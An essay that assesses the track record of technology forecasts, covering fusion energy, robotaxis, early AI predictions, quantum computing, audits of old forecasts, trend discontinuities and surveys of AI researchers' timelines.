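Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 and fitted curves to them. They estimated that the expected wait for a first plant feeding the grid was 19.3 years in about 1993, 28.3 years in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. These waits imply dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. If these estimates are right, the expected date stopped receding between 2013 and 2023, perhaps for the first time.

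This evidence is thin, though. Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts, including one writer's remark that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy. When they fitted straight lines instead of curves, the predicted wait for a first plant shrank by only 2.5 years per decade, rather than the ten years expected if forecasts were accurate. They could not rule out that it had not shrunk at all.

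Much of the recent optimism about fusion comes from private companies. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has now raised $4 billion and is finishing the assembly of SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts that it expects to produce more than ten times the power used to heat its plasma (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). It plans to have a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia supplying the grid in the early 2030s. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to run in 2025, but in August 2026 a post on its blog still described net energy from SPARC as a future achievement (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, has a schedule that runs to 2039.

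### Who gains from an early date

When fusion officials gave Congress a date, they were also making a case for funding. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it could show fusion to be scientifically feasible by 1980 if it had adequate funds, and Congress provided more than the administration had requested. In 1976 officials reported that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The responsible committee called the slippage "unacceptable", added money and told them to aim for the late 1990s. In 1984 officials told Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years off. Rowberg thinks this realization was a turning point, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates and its financial support declined. Program managers almost certainly learned that they would get more money if they predicted fusion sooner.

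Companies face the same pressure from investors. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, collected some of their promises whose dates have passed. Helion, an American start-up, expected scientific break-even by 2017. Tri Alpha expected a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a small prototype in five years. Manheimer predicts that all the start-ups will fail and chose the quotations to support that prediction, so the quotations are weak evidence of the companies' average accuracy.

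Helion currently promises to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. On September 8, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company was hedging on its timeline. A week later, Helion announced that its latest funding round had grown to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). The doubtful date evidently did not deter investors, who may have good reasons for their confidence.

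Critics also have projects they favor. Rafelski and Steinmetz dismiss large magnetic machines as a dead end and promote laser-driven and other alternatives. They write that they would be surprised if no fusion reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039, which is another forecast of fusion within 13 years.

Incentives can't fully explain the mistake, because people with nothing obvious to sell have made it too. A promoter's date is still useful as the earliest possible date, which assumes that every test works the first time and the money arrives on schedule, but it shouldn't be treated as a median.

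### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers controlled the brakes and throttle. Engineers spent the next 25 years working to automate the rest of the driving.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his son, who would reach driving age in four and a half years, wouldn't need a license. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel for 2021, and Lyft co-founder John Zimmer said that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the end of 2020.

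The Google project, by then a company called Waymo, began a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. The table scores each forecast against that driverless service and against general availability, meaning that people in most American towns can use a driverless car. General availability had not happened by December 2026.

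| Forecaster | Made | Named date | Ratio, first public service | Ratio, general availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | 2012 | 2017 | 1.6 | At least 2.8 |
| Urmson | 2015 | 2019 | 1.2 | At least 2.6 |
| Ford | 2016 | 2021 | 0.8 | At least 2.1 |
| Zimmer | 2016 | 2021 | 0.8 | At least 2.0 |
| Musk | 2019 | End of 2020 | 0.9 | At least 4.5 |

The forecasters did well by the first column of ratios, and three of them were slightly too cautious. By the second column, all of them were too optimistic by at least a factor of two. Neither column suits every forecast. The second is fair to Zimmer and Musk, who were talking about scale. Brin promised only that ordinary people could experience the cars. A blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one in October 2015, and counting that ride would lower Brin's ratio to 0.6. Ford's date was about right for the industry but wrong for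 Ford itself, which closed its self-driving affiliate, Argo AI, in 2022.

By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu was running a service of similar size in China. Waymo's fleet of about 2,500 cars made up less than one in 100,000 vehicles on American roads. One could reasonably say that driverless cars had arrived in San Francisco, but not in rural Ohio.

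Musk's record is much worse than the industry's. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists six of his forecasts, including a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017. When Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, it put safety staff in the cars. Keenable found 44 missed forecasts about AI and automation, 42 of them too optimistic. That share can't show that AI forecasters are usually too optimistic, because the list includes only forecasts that missed a deadline and leaves out capabilities that arrived before anyone expected them.

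The last 2% took so long partly because it takes so many miles to show statistically that driverless cars are safe. American car crashes kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, engineers need about three divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Companies can use simulations and count minor crashes instead, but the situations that kill people are rare and varied, and engineers can't fix failures they haven't yet seen.

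### The founders of AI

In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. In the same period, he said, computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

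IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, for a ratio of 3.9. The date for the theorem depends on how strictly one reads "important" and "discover". Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check cases in their 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, but the ideas were theirs (a ratio of 1.9). In 1996 a program written by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, on its own (3.9). If the theorem must be one that most mathematicians care about, the date might be 2026, with that year's AI proofs (6.9). Critics still disagree about the music, and the prediction about psychology failed.

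Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years, according to the *Timeline of AI timelines*. "Any work" includes plumbing and nursing, so the forecast is still unfulfilled, with a ratio of at least 3. The same year, the British statistician Irving John Good predicted that a machine far more intelligent than any person would exist by 2000. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later denied saying it.

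Other forecasts from the period were better. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer could play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. The *Timeline of AI timelines* describes this as being indistinguishable from a person, which is a much harder test. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time after five-minute conversations, well over the 30% that Turing's prediction implied. His forecast therefore has a ratio of about 1.5. In 1968 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", bet the Scottish chess master David Levy that a computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet and didn't lose a match to a computer until 1989, which gives McCarthy's forecast a ratio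 of 2.1.

Simon's mistake about chess was partly about hardware. In 1957 a chess program on an IBM 704 examined seven moves in each position, looked four half-moves ahead, and took about eight minutes. That is around 2,400 final positions, or five per second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million per second. That increase took roughly 25 doublings, one every 19 months. Meeting Simon's deadline by the same method would have required one every five months. He hoped that clever selection of moves would replace brute force, but in chess that took decades.

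### Quantum computers

Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, including the factoring that would break RSA encryption. In 2015 the cryptographer Michele Mosca published an unusually clear forecast. He gave a one in seven chance that someone would break a 2,048-bit RSA key with a quantum computer by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. Nobody had done it by early December 2026, which is the outcome Mosca thought most likely, and his 2031 date has not arrived, so quantum computing does not yet belong on the list of failures.

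The remaining wait depends on software as well as hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million by improving the method, a change that people tracking only hardware would have missed.

### Which causes of delay apply to software

Fusion was slow partly because each test needed a new machine. The middle path of the 1976 plan called for three machines in a row, built from 1979 to 1985, 1985 to 1991 and 1991 to 1998. Waiting for better data before choosing the first design could have pushed the last date to 2004. By contrast, a programmer can rerun a failed test the same afternoon. Large AI models depend on chips, power lines and data centers that take months or years to build, but one data center can run thousands of different experiments, and a finished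 model can be copied in hours.

Early AI fell behind predictions by as much as fusion did, even though it was software, so a technology that doesn't require building large facilities can still be slow to arrive. Programmers had to wait for faster computers and for ideas about perception and common sense, which were harder problems than they had recognized.

The need to be reliable in rare situations held back robotaxis, and it will also hold back software that treats patients or moves money. But a program that searches for a proof, or for a way into a computer network, can fail a thousand times and still matter if it succeeds once. So the slow progress of driverless cars is poor evidence about when a dangerous capability will first appear.

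Regulation and cost mostly delay wide use, and some people count that delay as a kind of warning. They have less effect on laboratory demonstrations, which don't need customers and often don't need a permit. A working fusion plant will have to compete with solar panels, which became cheap while physicists were building tokamaks. Cost was also a reason forecasters overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture.

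The head of an AI company who names an early date for a new capability may attract investors, staff and attention, just as the head of a fusion company may. That is a reason to discount the date, but it isn't evidence that AI has fusion's other problems.

### How the waits ended

Some of these technologies improved gradually. Chess programs played at the level of ordinary club players in the late 1960s and reached master level in 1983 and grandmaster level in 1988, so anyone who plotted their ratings had years of warning before one beat Kasparov.

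Fusion ignition came abruptly after years of delay. The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, and its managers aimed to achieve ignition by 2012. By the spring of 2021, its best shot had yielded only 0.17 megajoules. A shot that August yielded about 1.3 megajoules, and one in December 2022 yielded 3.15, more than 18 times the record from about 20 months earlier. Yields can jump like this because fusion heats the fuel, which causes more fusion, so past a certain point slightly better compression produces a much larger yield. Robotaxis also grew quickly after their long delay. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 400,000 less than two years later.

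In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, a physicist with 60 years in the field recalls the joke that a fusion reactor was 10 years away when the program was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20, and so on. He says people told the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

The joke can serve as a forecasting rule. If we know only that people have waited t years for a technology, a common estimate of the chance that it arrives within the next x years is x / (t + x). After 75 years of waiting, this gives fusion a 10/85, or 12%, chance of arriving in the coming decade. The rule would have beaten most fusion experts since 1955. But it gives at least a 25% chance of arrival within five years only during the first 15 years of waiting. Anyone who treated that chance as a warning would have had no new warning as ignition or electric engines approached.

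## What large collections of old forecasts show

Several researchers have scored whole books and reports of old predictions, including predictions that are rarely quoted. This avoids the bias toward famous mistakes, but the results still depend on who chose the documents, who judged which predicted technologies had arrived, and how the researchers treated forecasts that had not yet come true.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

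In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". An item counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

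About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Their worst ratings went to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defense against ballistic missiles. They disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

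When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, the forecasts about computing and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. He attributes this to the underlying components, which were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the scores, and one successful field in one book is weak evidence for it.

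Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that someone responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000 for each item, and that they would agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances between 17% and 83%, so the first 100 must have had chances above 83%.

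The forecasters were overconfident on either reading. If they gave every item a 92% chance and 45% arrived, their average Brier score was 0.47, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The hundred items on the main list can't show whether Kahn and Wiener were too cautious, because the only possible mistake was to expect something that didn't arrive. Excessive caution might show up in their 25 less likely innovations, or in the ten "radical possibilities" that they did not believe would happen by 2000, but Albright scored only the main list.

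### Forecasts with dates

Researchers can measure errors in years only if the forecasts name different dates. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used about 300 such forecasts, which consultants had scored for the US Defense Department. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the method and the time horizon affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, as Albright had found for computing, but they could not explain why from their data.

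Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, then ran the larger audit that supplied the 30% rule and the dictionary of vague words. The charity Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, for their rigor and relevance to its work. Mullins dropped one because it only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 761 usable forecasts about events at least ten years away, and her team could check 435. Of those, 152 (35%) came true within the allowed window. The rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic ones.

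Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late, but this holds only for the events that had happened. She removed 12 extreme errors from a set of 435 forecasts. Of the remaining 423 events, 236 had occurred, on average about a year sooner than forecast. The other 187, or 44%, had not occurred, and many of those forecasts must have been too early. But only 128 of the 435 forecasts concerned technology, and some of the 187 were figures for population or economic output, where a wrong figure doesn't mean that anything is late.

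Nine of the 12 extreme errors were events that happened at least 27 years earlier than predicted. Five of the nine had already happened when the forecasts were made, so they are not evidence of great surprises. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The team suspected that it was misreading forecasts like this one.

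Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that the horizon made no difference to how often forecasts were right. Her scoring rule is probably part of the reason. A ten-year forecast had to be right within a seven-year window, while a 30-year forecast had a 19-year window. Equal hit rates under that rule mean errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, so longer forecasts still missed by more years.

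### Trend lines against expert judgment

The table compares the forecasting methods in the audit. It uses Mullins's counts that exclude the extreme errors, and omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened at all | Happened on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Extending trends described in words | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Computer models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
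| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Expert panels | 58 | 33% | 17% |

Forecasts based on numerical trends look far more accurate than expert forecasts, but nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study, from 1964, that predicted a central data store. Much of the trend forecasts' lead comes from one NASA report, in which 19 of 28 forecasts were right. Without that report, about 38% of the trend forecasts were on time, the same as for the computer models. The methods were also used to forecast different things. Forty of the numerical forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which changes slowly.

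Expert panels succeeded 17% of the time, less than the 21% Mullins calculated for guesswork, although she states that every method beat guessing. Her test only checked whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better. The comparison was also hard on the forecasters, because she assumed that every event the imaginary guesser named would occur within 59 years, while real forecasters were marked down for events that never happened.

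The RAND experts were too optimistic about some inventions and too cautious about others. More than 50 years later, about two-thirds of their forecasts had not come true, but those that did came true a median of six years ahead of the forecast date. An average error computed only from the inventions that arrived would therefore make the panel look too cautious, while a simple hit rate would make it look far too optimistic.

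Fye and colleagues found that, in their data, expert methods produced the most forecasts that eventually came true. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when, and suggested dividing the work that way. In the larger audit, experts did worst at both. Almost all the evidence comes from one panel, so it would be rash to conclude that experts are generally bad at this, but little support remains for trusting them to predict whether something will happen.

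### Famous futurists

The engineer Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing for himself whose predictions to score. Most of their predictions were too vague or too distant to judge. Among those he could score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting predictions that were off by a year or two as essentially correct. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Neither number means much without the rules used to score the predictions.

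Luu also scored some people whose records he remembered as good, which makes them a biased sample. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who made rash ones. That is a sound way to win bets, but it doesn't show what new technology is coming.

Kurzweil forecasts by extending trends, and his record complicates the case for relying on them. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year annually. Luu found that it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that life expectancy had been growing linearly or more slowly. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date from 2011 to 2029. Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their fields in detail and learned from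 their errors, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything.

Other samples did less badly. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) judged the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". According to the blog post *The track record of futurists seems fine*, the three writers were good subjects because they had thought about advances resembling AI and clearly weren't famous just for having been right.

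### Predictions of human-level AI

The best-known collection of AI predictions appears in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which said when AI would match people. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

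Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' dates commonly differed by 50 years. Even so, 34 of the predictions put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. Cynics had long suspected that researchers favor dates about 20 years away, which make their work sound important but won't embarrass them during their careers. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

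Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet. The column they used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

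Armstrong then redid the analysis with the forecasters sorted correctly. Among researchers working specifically on general-purpose AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the cluster is real, but it is strongest among enthusiasts, and different groups do give different dates.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace led, also cleaned up the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions instead of 95, because it leaves out duplicates, survey results and statements that the same person repeated within ten years. The median date by Armstrong's method stayed at 2030. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them. Optimists may also be more likely to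 enter the field. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* page puts the size of such biases at decades.

Forecasters can keep predicting that a breakthrough is 20 years away in good faith. If it has the same chance of happening every year, an honest forecaster should give the same wait in 2010 as in 1990. The six predictions from before 1980 look too hopeful, since all of them expected AI in less than 30 years. But the median predicted date in the collection was still in the future in December 2026. Only people who expected human-level AI soon have had time to be wrong, so the collection can't show whether the whole group was too optimistic.

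Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs an insight nobody has had yet. One of their examples of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They take its age as a hint that it will probably not be solved soon. They would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster made a good case that AI needs no new insight, which many forecasters did not do.

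### How often progress jumps

A trend line gives warning only if progress stays close to it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, is the main attempt to count how often technologies depart from their trends. For each new record, the researchers used the earlier rate of progress to work out how many years of ordinary improvement it represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure that had been growing by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

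*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and measures sudden jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. In 12 trends (32%), there was a jump of at least a century and the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break convincing. Ten events caused the jumps in these 12 trends, including the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of some 7,000 years.

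AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper bound than an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had made a big jump, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. These estimates rest on one person's quick reading of encyclopedia articles.

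The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was expected to grow linearly or exponentially. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that naval ships had been following.

Grace puts the average rate at about one large, clear jump per thousand years of any given trend. At that rate, someone who follows one measure for a decade has about a 1% chance of seeing a jump, while someone who follows 100 independent measures should expect one every ten years. The modern rate could be higher, because the average includes long stretches of ancient history when very little changed. The study's two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at labeling images, had no jumps of even ten years' progress, though the image-labeling trend had only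 two years of earlier data.

People could have seen some of the jumps coming by watching a different trend. The Wright brothers' first airplane could fly about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Airplanes then gained speed and range, and the first one to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. People could have seen this coming years ahead from a chart of how far and how fast airplanes could fly, but not from a chart of Atlantic crossings. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles.

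Jumps also tend to come with faster progress. In 14 of the 15 trends where the growth rate changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. After a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, for example, the record operating temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Forecasters who keep using the old growth rate after a jump will probably underestimate progress again.

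The study's ten-year minimum for a jump is too coarse for someone who needs time to prepare. Grace mentions a 2008 chess program that was four years ahead of its trend, which is too small to count as a jump in the study. A team counting on five years to prepare would have lost most of that time. A smooth trend can also move too fast for anyone to react. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that it hardly matters whether a few specialists watched a number climb if the people making decisions didn't know what it meant.

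### How often forecasts are early, on time or late

Mullins's audit is the best source for overall rates, because an outside client chose the documents and the team scored the forecasts by written rules, though it added to those rules along the way. About 36% of the 423 forecasts came true on time, 20% came true outside the predicted window, and 44% had not come true when the team checked. Timing errors were roughly symmetrical among the forecasts that came true, so a reasonable split of the 20% is about 10% early and 10% late. Nobody can say how many of the 44% will never come true. The share that came true on time depends heavily on the counting method.

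| What is counted | Share on time |
|---|---|
| All 761 usable forecasts, if every unchecked one failed | 20% |
| The 435 checked forecasts | 35% |
| All 761, if every unchecked one succeeded | 63% |
| Only the 236 events that happened | 64% |

About one forecast in ten came true well before its date, but among forecasts of events that eventually happened, the share was nearly one in five. The larger figure is more relevant to someone who is already convinced that a capability is coming and only wants to know when. Neither figure includes inventions that no one predicted.

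It is also unclear which of these rates should apply to AI. Forecasts about computing did unusually well in two of the samples, and about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts came true. Those forecasts mostly extended visible trends, so they are a fair guide to AI abilities that researchers measure regularly. Forecasts of human-level AI have mostly relied on judgment, and the only ones anyone has been able to score are those that failed.

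## What surveys of AI researchers predicted

Surveys avoid some of the faults of collections of published predictions. The organizers choose whom to ask, so they can include people who would never have made a public forecast. They can also ask about small milestones that arrive soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A separate team ran a similar survey in 2019.

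### How the survey works

The survey organizers contact researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2023 they drew on six venues, and 2,778 people replied.

The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The organizers call this high-level machine intelligence. It covers plumbing and surgery as well as office work. The blogger thezvi calls it "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

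Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore supplies three points on a curve showing how the chance rises over time.

To fill in the rest of the curve, the organizers use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. For each person, they use the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. They then average everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The year that appears in headlines is when that average reaches 50%.

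A date calculated from the mean of the researchers' probabilities can differ from the median of their individual dates. If nine researchers give a 1% chance of arrival by 2040 and a tenth gives 91%, the mean is 10%, although none of them gave an answer close to that.

### How much the wording matters

The two ways of asking give different curves, though they ought to give the same one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. The table gives the median response to each question, including a second version of the main question that asks about jobs instead of tasks.

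| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every job | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

People asked for a year put even odds on every task at 20 years away, while people asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in 2019. It reports that waits were 57% shorter when people named years, but its coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale means they were about 43% shorter. Nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts, so the organizers average the answers to both.

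The forecasts for tasks and jobs differ even more. The average forecasts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of machines being able to do every job by 2116. The second date is 69 years after the first, but it should be no later, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every job.

The two questions differ in two small ways, but it's hard to believe that either explains a 69-year gap in the answers. More likely, many respondents have no settled view. The job question comes after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and perhaps thinking about an actual surgeon brings obstacles to mind that "every task" does not. Only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

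Readers mostly hear the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh also gave the later date for jobs.

Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has "very low" confidence in his choice to use the median respondent's probability instead of the mean, but it hardly changes the 50% date. That date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because he includes the job question. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

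The curve fitting matters least. A gamma curve can't generally pass through three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the combined result barely changed.

The method of averaging responses can change the forecast for a single milestone by ten years. Grace and colleagues reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the same survey using the median shape and scale of the respondents' forecast curves, and got 2059.

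### Five surveys and one large shift

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds on every task | Even odds on every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 figure is not quite comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet, so it should have produced an earlier date. The 2016 answers give 2058 when averaged by their method, so opinion had hardly moved. They also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again and got usable answers from 49. This group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be due to chance.

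The 2022 survey gave almost the same date again. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported it as 2059. In the next survey, a little over a year later, the date for tasks was 13 years earlier and the date for jobs was 48 years earlier. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

Whether that shift counts as a warning depends on how high a probability someone needs before acting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 group gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. The 2016 group had put the 10% mark nine years away. Someone who would act on a 10% chance within five years therefore had a warning by October 2023, but not in 2016. The 2023 forecast was still too low for someone who needed a 25% chance within five years, because the average didn't reach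 even 20% until 2031.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought" but does not give a median date for every task. Parts of the survey were out of date almost immediately. The median respondent had expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in the same month as the survey, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?"

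### Scoring the milestones

Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored until it arrives, but the survey organizers also ask about narrower abilities, which they often define more strictly than the short names suggest. Go is the usual example. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months before the 2016 survey began. But the survey question was about beating the best players after practicing on no more games than they had played, which is much harder and which nobody has clearly done.

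In 2016 the survey organizers asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year if it tried. Outsiders can't observe feasibility, so the arrival dates below are those of public demonstrations. This makes the 2016 forecasts look slightly more optimistic than they were.

| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | Arrival | Ratio of actual to forecast wait |
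|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top poker players | 2016 | Mid-2021 | July 2019 | 0.6 |
| Beat human testers at Atari games | 2016 | Late 2033 | March 2020 | 0.2 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | November 2022 | 0.7 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About March 2023 | 0.9 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2049 or later | November 2025 | At most 0.3 |
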